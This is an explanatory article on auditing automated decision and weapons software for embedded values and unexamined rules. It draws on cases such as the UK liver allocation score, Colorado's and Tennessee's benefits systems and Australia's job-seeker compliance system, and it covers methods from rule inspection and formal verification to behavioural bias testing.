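# Auditing Automated Weapons and Decision Software for Embedded Values and Unexamined Rules

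## How values and rules enter automated systems

Hospitals, welfare agencies, employers and armed forces use software that makes or shapes decisions about people. An automated decision system makes or largely determines a decision, such as whether an agency pays someone a benefit. A decision-support system ranks or recommends options, such as military targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system is commonly defined as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it (Blanchard and Bruun, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, SIPRI, 2024).

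All automated weapons and decision software contain judgements about what matters and how much. Such a judgement is an embedded value when the design fixes it, whether or not anyone stated it. These systems also apply rules, some of which are unexamined, meaning that no one with authority over the matter has checked and approved them. Auditors try to find both the embedded values and the unexamined rules. This is harder than looking for malfunctions, because a system can harm people even when each component does what its designers intended.

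The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme, introduced in 2018, is a civilian example. It covers about half of all donated livers and, after the highest-priority cases, offers most of them to the adult with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated survival over five years with that particular liver minus their estimated survival over the same period on the waiting list.

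In April 2025 seven patient organisations objected in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that counting only five years of benefit understates what younger people gain from a transplant. As an invented example, suppose a woman of 30 would live two and a half years without a transplant and forty with one, while a man of 65 would live nine months without and twelve years with. The transplant adds 37.5 years to her life and 11.25 to his. If the same predictions are cut off at five years, her benefit is 2.5 years and his is 4.25, so he gets the liver even though the predictions and the subtraction are correct. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write that some younger patients seem unable to receive a transplant, however ill they are. The patient organisations accept that fewer people now die waiting.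 In late 2025 NHSBT was still working through changes from a formal review.

What should a reviewer have looked for here, and where?

### What an audit examines

An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated standard, by its owner or an outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI models, distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system and of the organisation that runs it. An auditor could verify that the liver software computes the published score without evaluating whether the score is a good one.

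What a passed audit means therefore depends on what was audited, against what standard, by whom, and with what access. An audit may examine the code, the survival models inside it, the decisions it produces, or the committee that chose the goal. The standard matters at least as much as the object. The same liver software may do well against a policy of maximising five-year benefit and badly against total years of life gained. The auditor may be the operator's own staff, who know the system but have an interest in the result, or an outsider, who has no such interest but usually lacks that knowledge. Access limits what an outsider can find. The patient organisations could see that age affected the liver score, but they complained that the weight of each variable was unclear and asked for peer review of the calculation.

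Audits differ in how much auditors take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors assume less and check more claims directly, until they can rule out deception as well as honest error. This checking costs more and requires a standard to check against, but nobody has written one for many embedded values.

### Where a value can sit

A system's objective defines what counts as success. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered for donated livers: transplant the sickest first (need), transplant those who will live longest afterwards (utility), or transplant those whose survival improves most (benefit). A different person would receive the liver under each goal. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working unit began comparing allocation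 systems in November 2013, with instructions to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. A year later it recommended benefit. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built one model of survival on the list and another of survival after transplant. For patients whose data had not been used to build the models, they then simulated who would have received livers under each model and under the combined score. Such a simulation shows what follows from each objective. Choosing between preventing a death this month and giving someone else a longer life is still a moral judgement, and in this case the record shows who made it.

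A model learns to predict a recorded quantity, called a label, which may only stand in for what people care about. Five-year survival, for example, stands in for the benefit of a transplant. In a military system, the label might be a record of past targets. Blanchard and Bruun point out that even an accurate record can mislead. If forces watched certain places or groups more closely, they found more targets there, and a model trained on the record will reproduce that pattern of surveillance.

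People choose a system's input variables, the facts it may take into account. The liver score uses 21 characteristics of the recipient and 7 of the donor, according to a BMJ blog post. One of them, whether the patient was in hospital, was statistically significant in the models for patients without cancer, but NHSBT set its weight to zero on 23 May 2023, after two committees had discussed it. An auditor who saw only the table of weights would find the zero but not the reason for it. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that deleting a protected attribute such as race does not stop a model from treating people differently by race, because other variables encode it indirectly. Targeting software can have the opposite problem, using age, gender or race as a proxy for whether a person is a combatant, which the system cannot observe.

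The threshold is the score above which the system acts. It expresses a value judgment as a number, and a section below explains the arithmetic.

Defaults determine what happens when information is missing. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system for enforcing the duties of job seekers on income support. Under it, a person who has repeatedly missed appointments or other tasks must satisfy an official that they had a reasonable excuse. A claimant who doesn't establish one, perhaps because they are ill or homeless, is treated as having none. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets the opposite default by requiring an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. A targeting system that fills a blank field with "military" reverses that rule, though the line of code that does so may look routine.

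A value can also enter through an exception that the designers left out. Until 2022, Australian law required officials to cancel the payment of a job seeker who reached the last stage of the compliance process without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion and required them to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling, but nobody changed the system to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their income support this way and that quality checks at both responsible agencies had missed the error.

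Finally, a system may encounter cases that no one imagined. Blanchard and Bruun give several examples from war. Software that estimates civilian harm may fail to recognise someone in a wheelchair if its data included no disabled people, and a tool trained to detect threats in the countryside may misjudge them in a city. If Western churches represent all protected buildings in the training data, other places of worship may go unprotected. Design documents would not mention these outcomes because nobody chose them.

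Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted such problems by origin in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which much later work on the subject follows. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Preexisting bias comes from society, through its institutions or the attitudes of the people who commission and build the system; the skewed surveillance record is an example. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology or from the way designers put human matters into a form a computer can handle. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users, the population or the state of knowledge no longer match what the designers assumed. Blanchard and Bruun apply nearly the same division to military AI, under the headings of society, development and use.

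Auditors can use the division to decide when to look, since no inspection before release can find a mismatch that has yet to arise. It is less useful for assigning blame, because a design choice can move from one category to another. The liver score's five-year horizon, for example, began as a technical limit. According to PSC Support and the other patient organisations, longer follow-up data did not exist when the scheme started. More data have since accumulated, so keeping the five-year horizon is now a choice.

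### The cost ratio in a threshold

Take software that flags benefit claims for suspected fraud. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_wrong the cost of flagging an honest claimant, and C_miss the cost of letting a fraudulent claim through. Correct decisions cost nothing. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

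(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

and, after rearrangement, when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form, in which correct decisions can also have costs. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows step by step how the general form reduces to the version above.

An auditor can use the formula to work out from a threshold how the two errors were weighted. If a threshold t is the best one, then C_wrong / C_miss must equal t / (1 − t). A threshold of 0.1 therefore implies that a wrongful flag is one ninth as bad as a miss. Among a thousand claimants who each score exactly 0.1, about a hundred are fraudulent and nine hundred honest, so an agency with that threshold accepts nine hundred wrongful flags in order to get a hundred correct ones. At 0.5, the usual default in standard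 learning methods, the two errors have equal weight, and a programmer can make that judgement by leaving the default unchanged. If wrongful flags have no weight, C_wrong is zero, the threshold falls to zero, and the best policy is to flag everyone.

The fact that few agencies flag everyone is weak evidence that they give weight to the people they flag, because C_wrong may consist entirely of the operator's own costs, such as investigators' time. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a legitimate purchase is costly because it annoys a customer, and the cost counted is the bank's. A threshold may also reflect only how many cases the staff can handle in a week. The implied ratio then describes how the agency acts in effect, whatever anyone there believes. The ratio also doesn't show how large the costs are, since a threshold of 0.1 fits costs of 1 and 9 as well as costs of 1,000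 and 9,000. Inferring the ratio from the threshold also requires scores that are accurate probabilities, and many are not.

Elkan proved that a developer can also build in the ratio by changing the mix of training examples instead of the threshold. To make a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 act as though the threshold were 0.1, the developer keeps all the fraudulent examples and only one ninth of the honest ones. An auditor who looked only at the threshold would wrongly conclude that the two errors had equal weight, when one had nine times the weight of the other. Elkan advised against this method on technical grounds, preferring to train on the unaltered data and set the threshold openly. Auditors have a further reason to prefer an open threshold, because it keeps the value judgement in one place where they can read it.

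The same formula applies to a system that marks objects as military targets, where errors kill civilians instead of harming honest claimants. Because the formula gives one ratio for everybody, it does not measure whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Researchers have devised separate fairness measures for that.

### Three kinds of fault

A mistranslated rule is a rule whose code departs from the law or policy it should carry out. The best-known example is Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers encoded rules that conflicted with the governing law. The Australian cancellations after 2022 are another. An auditor finds this fault by comparing the code with the law or policy itself. Checking the code only against an agency's business rules can miss the fault, because those rules may contradict the statute. In *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s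 report*, the head of Australia's employment department (DEWR) lists separate reviews for the two comparisons, one of whether decisions follow the legislation and another of the IT system against policy and business rules.

A harmful rule is one that does harm even when the code carries it out faithfully. Before the 2022 amendment, the Australian system cancelled payments because the statute required it. Comparing the code with the law would have found no defect, and anyone who objected that cancellation leaves people already below the poverty line with nothing was objecting to the law itself. When the law changed, the same code became a mistranslation. The five-year horizon in the liver score is also a harmful rule if the patient organisations are right about younger patients, but an auditor needs a standard from outside the rule to judge whether they are.

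An unrepresented harm is one that the design does not account for. The liver score compares predicted lengths of survival, so two patients with identical predictions receive identical scores even if one can work and the other cannot sleep. PSC Support and its co-signatories report that some people on the list have thought of suicide, and they ask for quality of life to become a variable. They concede that it is hard to measure fairly across different liver diseases, so there may be a defensible reason for leaving it out. However, the system's own data will not reveal the omission, because they can only show whether patients lived as long as predicted.

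*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that when a software agent's objective covers only one aspect of its environment, the objective "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The paper's example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box, which will probably knock over a vase in its path. The size of the damage does not affect the robot's choice, because even a small gain in reward outweighs any damage that the reward does not count.

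A design is morally indifferent if it gives no weight to harm suffered by some people, or has no variable for recording that harm. The term describes the design and implies nothing about anyone's attitude. The working unit behind the liver score was told to reduce deaths and lengthen lives, but the score does not account for a patient's misery. An official who cares nothing for claimants may operate a system designed to weigh their losses carefully.

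Reviewers can look for these faults in three ways. Rule inspection compares a system's code and decision tables with the law or policy behind them. A behavioural audit judges a system by its outputs on chosen or real cases, without needing the code. Weapons review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the treaty's parties, examines whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Critics argue that a design can pass all three and still give no moral weight to the people it harms.

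## Checking the rules in the code against the law

A reviewer can catch a bad rule before it harms anyone if the rule is written down. She can ask which law authorises it, compare the two texts, and sometimes prove that the code gives the lawful result for every possible applicant. Testers who look only at a system's decisions can't prove this, because they see only the cases they try. Inspecting rules is little use for a model that learned its behaviour from data and has no written rules. But most modern American benefits systems keep their rules in a separate component, a rules engine, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025). A reviewer with access could read them there.

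American agencies usually have to publish a new rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. They must also give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking away a benefit. The law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software bypasses both safeguards. A programmer who changes a rule's meaning while coding it has made new policy for thousands of people, without publishing it and often without noticing. A claimant who loses her benefit can't tell whether the agency got her facts wrong or applied a rule that no law contains. Citron thought courts should give this accidental policy no deference. In practice, she wrote, it gets more deference than a properly adopted rule, because judges can't see it and people tend to trust computers.

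### How policy changes in translation

The benefits systems in Citron's article store policy in decision tables, which list conditions and the result that follows from each. A separate engine applies the tables to the facts of a person's case. Turning a statute into tables can change its meaning, because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English and programmers rarely know benefits law. Programmers may also prefer yes-or-no questions, so a rule with many exceptions can lose some of them. Officials share the blame when an office's informal practices are written into the code as if they were law.

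Colorado launched its Benefits Management System in September 2004 to handle Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash welfare. State programmers wrote the decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine. Citron requested the tables under freedom of information law and received the programmers' notes on their corrections. From these she reported more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. The true number was probably higher, because the notes covered only errors that someone had noticed. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) repeats the figure but describes the 900 as rules that had never gone through public comment, so Citron's 2008 article is the better source for the count of errors.

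One of the rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law. Another turned away pregnant women for being "not in an approved facility". The system also gave food stamps to some college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. A Denver newspaper reported the cancer problem in May 2005, and programmers fixed it in March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers typed in fictitious data to make the system give correct answers, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

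Each of these rules contradicted a provision in the statute book, so a reviewer could have found the errors by checking the tables against it, but nobody did so in time. EDS had not tested the system for policy mistakes, and the state piloted it for only twenty days in a few counties.

By 2005, people seeking public assistance in Florida had to apply online and choose their status from a menu. That year, the menu had no option for relatives seeking benefits on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. They had no other way to apply, and caseworkers could not overrule a refusal that the software did not record. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to add the option. A reviewer who had read only Florida's decision tables might have found no errors, so rule inspection has to cover the questions a system presents as well as how it processes the answers.

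Later systems made similar mistakes. In 2023 officials discovered that systems in 29 states were checking Medicaid renewals by household, although the rules required them to check each person. Hundreds of thousands of children, as well as some adults, wrongly lost coverage. The Digital Government Hub, which recounts the episode, also found that neither the federal government nor any state had made its coded eligibility rules openly accessible, although Citron had recommended this seventeen years earlier.

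### Errors that emerged in court

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed. The algorithm cut an amputee's care on the ground that he had "no foot problems". Calo and Citron write that nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients were worse off, and that severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a toilet. The litigants found the errors, and under cross-examination the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed them and often lacked the expertise to detect them. A federal court ordered the state to stop using the system.

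The amputee's case shows why someone who understands the subject has to read the rules. A table that gives fewer hours to a person with fewer foot problems is complete and consistent, but someone with no foot also counts as having "no foot problems". A nurse would see that mistake at once.

Tennessee's system is better documented because a judge examined it in detail. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it began using eligibility software that the consultancy Deloitte had built around business rules. In August 2024, after a five-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The plaintiffs did not win on every issue, but they won on the main one, which was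 that the software had failed to check all the categories under which people might qualify before it ended their coverage.

Michael Hill was one of them. He qualified as a "disabled adult child", a category that ignores Social Security income. When TennCare moved his record into the new system, the conversion put him in a different category, called Pickle after a federal amendment, which ignores much less income. The software applied the Pickle rule correctly, found that his income was too high, and began to end his coverage. It had no step to check every other category first. For several months, the system also failed to consistently load the indicators that should have prompted a review for such categories.

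Reading the eligibility rules would not have revealed why DiJuana Davis lost her coverage. The old system had given her family and another family the same case number, so the conversion merged their records. TennCare's letters went to the wrong address, and when nobody replied, the software cut off Davis and her five children. She missed an operation that TennCare had already approved.

If-then rules also generated the letters by inserting text into templates. Every termination letter included the statement that TennCare had looked at the person "for different kinds of coverage". No condition controlled that statement, so it appeared whether or not it was true, and the court found it misleading. An inspector could have found this problem by comparing the letter template with the eligibility tables before TennCare sent any letters.

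Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals and resolved 74,629 (84%) in the enrollee's favour without a hearing. This doesn't mean 84% of terminations were wrong, because some people may have won by sending in a missing document and the figure leaves out everyone who never appealed. But it suggests that TennCare was relying on appeals to catch errors that checks before launch should have caught. The National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024) highlights the judge's finding that the agency "sat on its hands for months before it fixed system-wide errors". The court then ordered the parties to mediate over a remedy, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*.

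### Methods of inspection

Citron proposed that agencies publish their code, keep an audit trail of the rules applied at each step of every decision, and run test cases written by independent policy experts before launch and whenever the policy changes. Ho, Martin and colleagues argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025) that American law already requires something like this for AI in benefits decisions. Courts decide how much process a person is owed partly by weighing the risk of a wrongful deprivation, and an agency that has never measured its system's errors doesn't know that risk. Their examples include Michigan's automated fraud detector, which accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93% of the time.

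Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), were more concerned with consistency. They proposed technical tools that an agency could use to prove it had applied one rule, fixed in advance, to everybody. Such proof protects people against secret changes and favouritism, but it would not have helped the cancer patients in Colorado, because a system can apply an unlawful rule consistently. To find an unlawful rule, a reviewer has to check the rule against the law.

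The simplest way to check the code against the law is to trace each rule to the provision that authorises it, and each provision to the rule or question that carries it out. This reveals rules that have no legal authority, such as Colorado's income limit for cancer patients, and provisions that the software omits, such as relatives' right to apply in Florida. The work is slow but needs no mathematics, and a lawyer can do most of it.

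Checking the rules in the code against the law requires code that people can take apart. When Colorado commissioned independent assessments of its system in 2025, the assessors found "spaghetti code" so interdependent that even small changes were risky. The state concluded that rebuilding from scratch, at an estimated $140 million to $190 million, was safer than repair, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

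Outsiders who can't see the code can still check the reasons an agency gives against the written rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) does this for food assistance in California. The researchers encoded the state's eligibility manual as formal rules, took 50 cases from a public database of appeal decisions, and built a system to check whether the agency's explanation in each case agreed with those rules. They chose the cases to cover five grounds of eligibility, including income, residency and student status. The study shows how to check the notice sent to the claimant, which is often the only public account of a decision. Because all 50 cases came from disputes, they can't be used to estimate how often the agency errs.

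A reviewer can also check a decision table on its own for situations that no row covers or where two rows apply. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) presents algorithms that automate this check for a common industry notation. They treat each input as a dimension and each row as a box in the resulting space, so overlapping rows appear as intersecting boxes and missing rows as empty regions. The boxes also make the results easier to read, because the method can report gaps in larger pieces. For one large table, it listed 518 missing rules, which a person can work through, while an existing commercial editor listed 43,552.

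Static analysis examines a program without running it. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, used it to find ambiguous date calculations in programs that implement laws. For example, if a claimant must apply within one month of 31 January, the last day could be 28 February or some day in March. Software libraries return different dates, so a programmer who picks one adopts an unexamined rule, probably without knowing it. The researchers defined date arithmetic precisely, proved properties of it with a proof assistant, and built an analysis that flags ambiguous calculations. It found several in a coded version of the French housing benefit.

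Ordinary testing requires the tester to know the right answer, which for a complicated tax return may be as hard to compute as the return itself. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) avoids this by having the tester take two related cases and state how their results must compare. If the law gives blind people a larger deduction, then of two otherwise identical taxpayers, the blind one must not owe more. In Colorado, a tester could have entered the cases of two women with breast cancer who differed only in income. The law set no income limit for them, so different answers would have exposed the rule without access to the code. The method fails when an error affects both cases alike.

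Formal verification uses proof instead of examples, so it needs the law written in a language with an exact meaning. *Catala* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, introduced a language for this purpose. Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. In most programming languages, the programmer has to rearrange these into one long chain of conditions. Catala keeps the statute's order by using a logic of defaults, in which a general rule holds unless a higher-priority exception applies, so a lawyer can read the code alongside the text. The team used it for parts of the American tax code and for French family benefits, where their results differed from those of OpenFisca, an existing model of French taxes and benefits.

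Catala's compiler turns the lawyer-readable version of the rules into code a computer can run, and its core steps have been proved to preserve the rules' meaning. The proof doesn't cover the translation from French law into Catala, where people still have to compare the two texts and agree that they match.

Once a law is written in Catala, software can search it for cases where no rule applies or two rules conflict. *CUTECat* (2024) runs a Catala program on one invented household and records the conditions that determined the result. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to find a household that would make the program follow a different path, and repeats the process. For the French housing benefit, whose code is 19,655 lines long including the text of the law, it generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time. The method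 suits benefits law because the calculations contain no loops, which often make such searches fail in other software.

### A worked example: the food-stamp time limit

Citron uses food-stamp rules to show how programmers can oversimplify the law. When she wrote, federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. She feared that a programmer would code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Congress has since changed the programme, but the old rule is still a useful example.

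Citron gives the number of exceptions but doesn't list them, so the six below (rows 2 to 7) are simplified from the federal regulations of the time. The table applies to people who are out of work.

| Row | Months received | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than three | Any | Continue |
| 2 | Three or more | Under 18, or 50 or older | Continue |
| 3 | Three or more | Medically unfit for work | Continue |
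| 4 | Three or more | Parent of a child in the household | Continue |
| 5 | Three or more | Lives in a household with a child | Continue |
| 6 | Three or more | Excused under the general work rules, for example to care for an incapacitated person | Continue |
| 7 | Three or more | Pregnant | Continue |
| 8 | Three or more | None of the above | Stop |

Row 6 is the row a programmer is most likely to leave out, because it refers to another set of rules that someone would have to find and code. A search for gaps won't reveal the omission. Row 8 covers everyone the other rows miss, so the table still gives exactly one kind of answer for every person.

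The reviewer therefore needs a statement of what the law requires, written separately from the table. Let E1 to E6 stand for the six exceptions in order, each true or false for a given person, and let m be the number of months received. A person is exempt if at least one of the six is true. The reviewer then tries to prove that the table never stops an exempt person's food stamps.

A checker tries to break the property. Without row 6, the table stops benefits when m ≥ 3 and E1, E2, E3, E4 and E6 are all false. So the checker asks a solver for values that satisfy three conditions at once:

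- (E1 or E2 or E3 or E4 or E5 or E6)
- m ≥ 3
- not (E1 or E2 or E3 or E4 or E6)

The first condition requires one exception to be true, and the third rules out all of them but E5. The solver returns m = 3, with E5 true and the rest false. These values describe a healthy woman of 34 who isn't pregnant, has no child at home, and is out of work because she looks after her disabled father. The law lets her keep her food stamps, but the table stops them.

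If the programmer restores row 6, the third condition also excludes E5. The solver then has to make at least one exception true and all six false, which is impossible. It reports that no such person exists, and this result is proven for every combination of inputs.

Ordinary tests could easily have missed her case. Six yes-or-no exceptions and a yes-or-no question about the three months give 128 combinations in theory, and the faulty table gives the wrong answer for only one of them. Fifty tests drawn at random from the 128 would miss it about two times in three, and real benefits systems have far more than seven conditions.

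The proof shows only that the table satisfies the property, and the property may itself be wrong. If the reviewer also forgot about carers when she wrote down who is exempt, the solver would not detect their omission from the table. Two people should therefore write the table and the property separately, each working from the statute. The property also checks only that exempt people keep their food stamps, so a table that never stopped anyone's food stamps would satisfy it. It would not catch errors like Colorado's payments to ineligible students, so a reviewer needs a second property for people who should not receive the benefit.

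If the form has no question about whether the applicant cares for someone and the software fills in "no", the woman in the example loses her food stamps even though the solver has proved the table correct. Checks also don't help if officials never run them or ignore the results, a problem that a later section discusses using the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### Language models as translators and checkers

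The main practical argument against this approach is that lawyers and programmers take a long time to write the law in a formal language. Researchers have recently tried using language models to do much of the work.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model translate statutes, regulations and precedent into an extended version of Catala that can also express obligations and time. A solver then tests the result against properties such as "the tax owed is never negative" by looking for an input that makes the tax negative, as in the food-stamp example. The paper cites an experiment on French tax law in which 88.8% of the Catala code GPT-4.1 wrote was syntactically valid. This means the computer can read the code, but the code can still misstate the law, as Colorado's 900 rules did.

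*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) compares a language model working alone with one that translates for a logic program. The researchers asked GPT-4o to find an inconsistency in the American tax code, and it succeeded with one of three differently worded prompts. When they used the model to help write the provisions as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, the rules exposed the inconsistency more reliably. Three prompts to a 2024 model are weak evidence about models in general, but the proposed division of labour is still sensible because a logic program gives the same answer every time and shows its steps.

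A model might also compare code with statutes directly, without the translation step. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) tests this on phone apps by having six models match pieces of code to the articles they may breach in three privacy statutes. GPT-4o was the most stable overall, but results varied with the task, the country's law and the amount of code provided. An uneven checker can still be useful for finding possible violations, since a person can review each one, but it is much less useful for declaring code lawful.

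*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that frontier language models still fail on chains of exceptions when they apply rules themselves. Citron worried about the same structure in the food-stamp law. As an alternative, the paper presents an engine that compiles written rules into constraints for a solver. An immigration solicitor with more than twenty years' experience wrote the cases for the scenarios on British nationality law and validated the formal version of the rules.

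Someone who knows the law has to read at least the code or the property it is checked against, and this step is hard to automate. If one model writes both from the same misreading of a statute, the solver will confirm that they agree even though both are wrong.

### Terms that resist coding

Much of the law uses terms that lawyers call open-textured, meaning that no list of precise conditions covers everything that might count. Florida, for example, limits how long a family can receive cash assistance but allows more time in cases of "hardship". A critic can say that rule inspection therefore works only on the easy part of the law, while the decisions that matter most to people in trouble depend on words like "hardship", "good cause" and "reasonable".

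Citron agrees that agencies should not automate these decisions. Software can apply a rule, such as a speed limit of fifty miles an hour, but someone has to judge each case under a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. She suggests signs that a law contains a standard: it says that an official "may" do something, lets people plead circumstances that nobody could list in advance, or requires the official to weigh conflicting considerations.

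Software can handle hardship without defining it by sending the case to a person, as Florida's did. A caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances amounted to hardship, and entered the answer. This routing is a precise rule, so a reviewer can check that no family reaches the time limit and loses its payments unless a person has recorded a decision about hardship. Australia's job-seeker compliance system, which kept cancelling payments after the law had changed, would have failed such a check.

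The person may still not exercise any judgement. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised their computers' recommendations, yet vast numbers of errors went through. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Florida's hardship decision is better protected, because the caseworker has to answer before the software recommends anything. Citron allows that the bias may be weaker in such cases, though the wording of a question on the screen can still mislead. She would also have the software require officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor, so that a later reviewer can read them.

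People also have to know that they can ask for a human decision. TennCare had a policy of excusing missed deadlines for good cause, but its termination letters didn't mention the policy, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held that this omission violated due process.

Another weakness in the reply to the critic is that agencies can avoid the problem by changing the policy. Routing cases to people costs money, and automation usually comes with promises to cut staff. Citron reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. If an agency drops a hardship exception for that reason, a reviewer who compares its code with its policy will find no discrepancy.

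## Testing a system's decisions for bias

A behavioural audit judges a system by its outputs. Its main attraction is that it can capture the effects of removing a rule. If an agency drops a hardship exception, for example, an auditor can still count the families who lose their payments.

An auditor can test a system's decisions for bias without seeing its code, which vendors often keep secret. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe, told ProPublica that the program's specific calculations were proprietary. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested the program without them. They used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They kept the scores given before trial, matched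 them to court records, and checked who had faced a new charge within two years.

A behavioural audit can also catch effects that nobody wrote into the code. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. The software did not consider race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every neighbourhood around them got the service. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) traces this to correlations between race and other inputs. A reviewer would have found no rule about race in the code, but could have seen the pattern by comparing a delivery map with census data.

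Behavioural audits measure the results people get from a system, which those people often can't judge for themselves. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, point out that a user of a personalised service sees only her own results, not her neighbours'. They built a plug-in to monitor the personalised media that consenting users saw. Similarly, a refused benefit claimant can't tell whether the system approved other people with the same facts, but an auditor who collects many decisions can.

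### Comparing outcome rates

The simplest behavioural audit sorts people into groups and compares the share of each group that got the good outcome. Suppose a screening tool puts forward 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women for interview. The selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67.

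Under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for employers, an impact ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of adverse impact, so this tool fails. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. The rule belongs to the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. Plaintiffs usually rely on statistics to prove such a case. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the doctrine was one of the main reasons researchers developed outcome-based fairness measures. New York City's audit law for hiring software (covered in a later section) also uses the impact ratio.

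The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an agency approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98 and the agency passes easily. But people in the second group are twice as likely to be refused, at 4% compared with 2%. Both descriptions are accurate, so an auditor who reports only one has chosen which difference matters.

Whether unequal outcomes count as a wrong is a political question, and the American government has changed its answer. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the federal guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House, for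 review, a rule that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). People could still sue over disparate impact, because that liability comes from the statute itself.

A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end employers' duty to keep selection data by race, sex and ethnicity. It may affect auditors more, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio without those records.

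### Comparing errors

Selection rates don't show whether the system was right about the people it selected. To check this, the auditor needs to know how each case turned out, and can then calculate several measures for each group:

- The base rate is the share of the group who actually have the trait the system looks for, such as a fraudulent claim.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags anyway.
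- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the trait.

A system has predictive parity if its positive predictive value (PPV) is the same for every group. It is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to have the trait in every group. A system can have one without the other, because calibration compares people at each score separately, while predictive parity compares everyone above the decision threshold.

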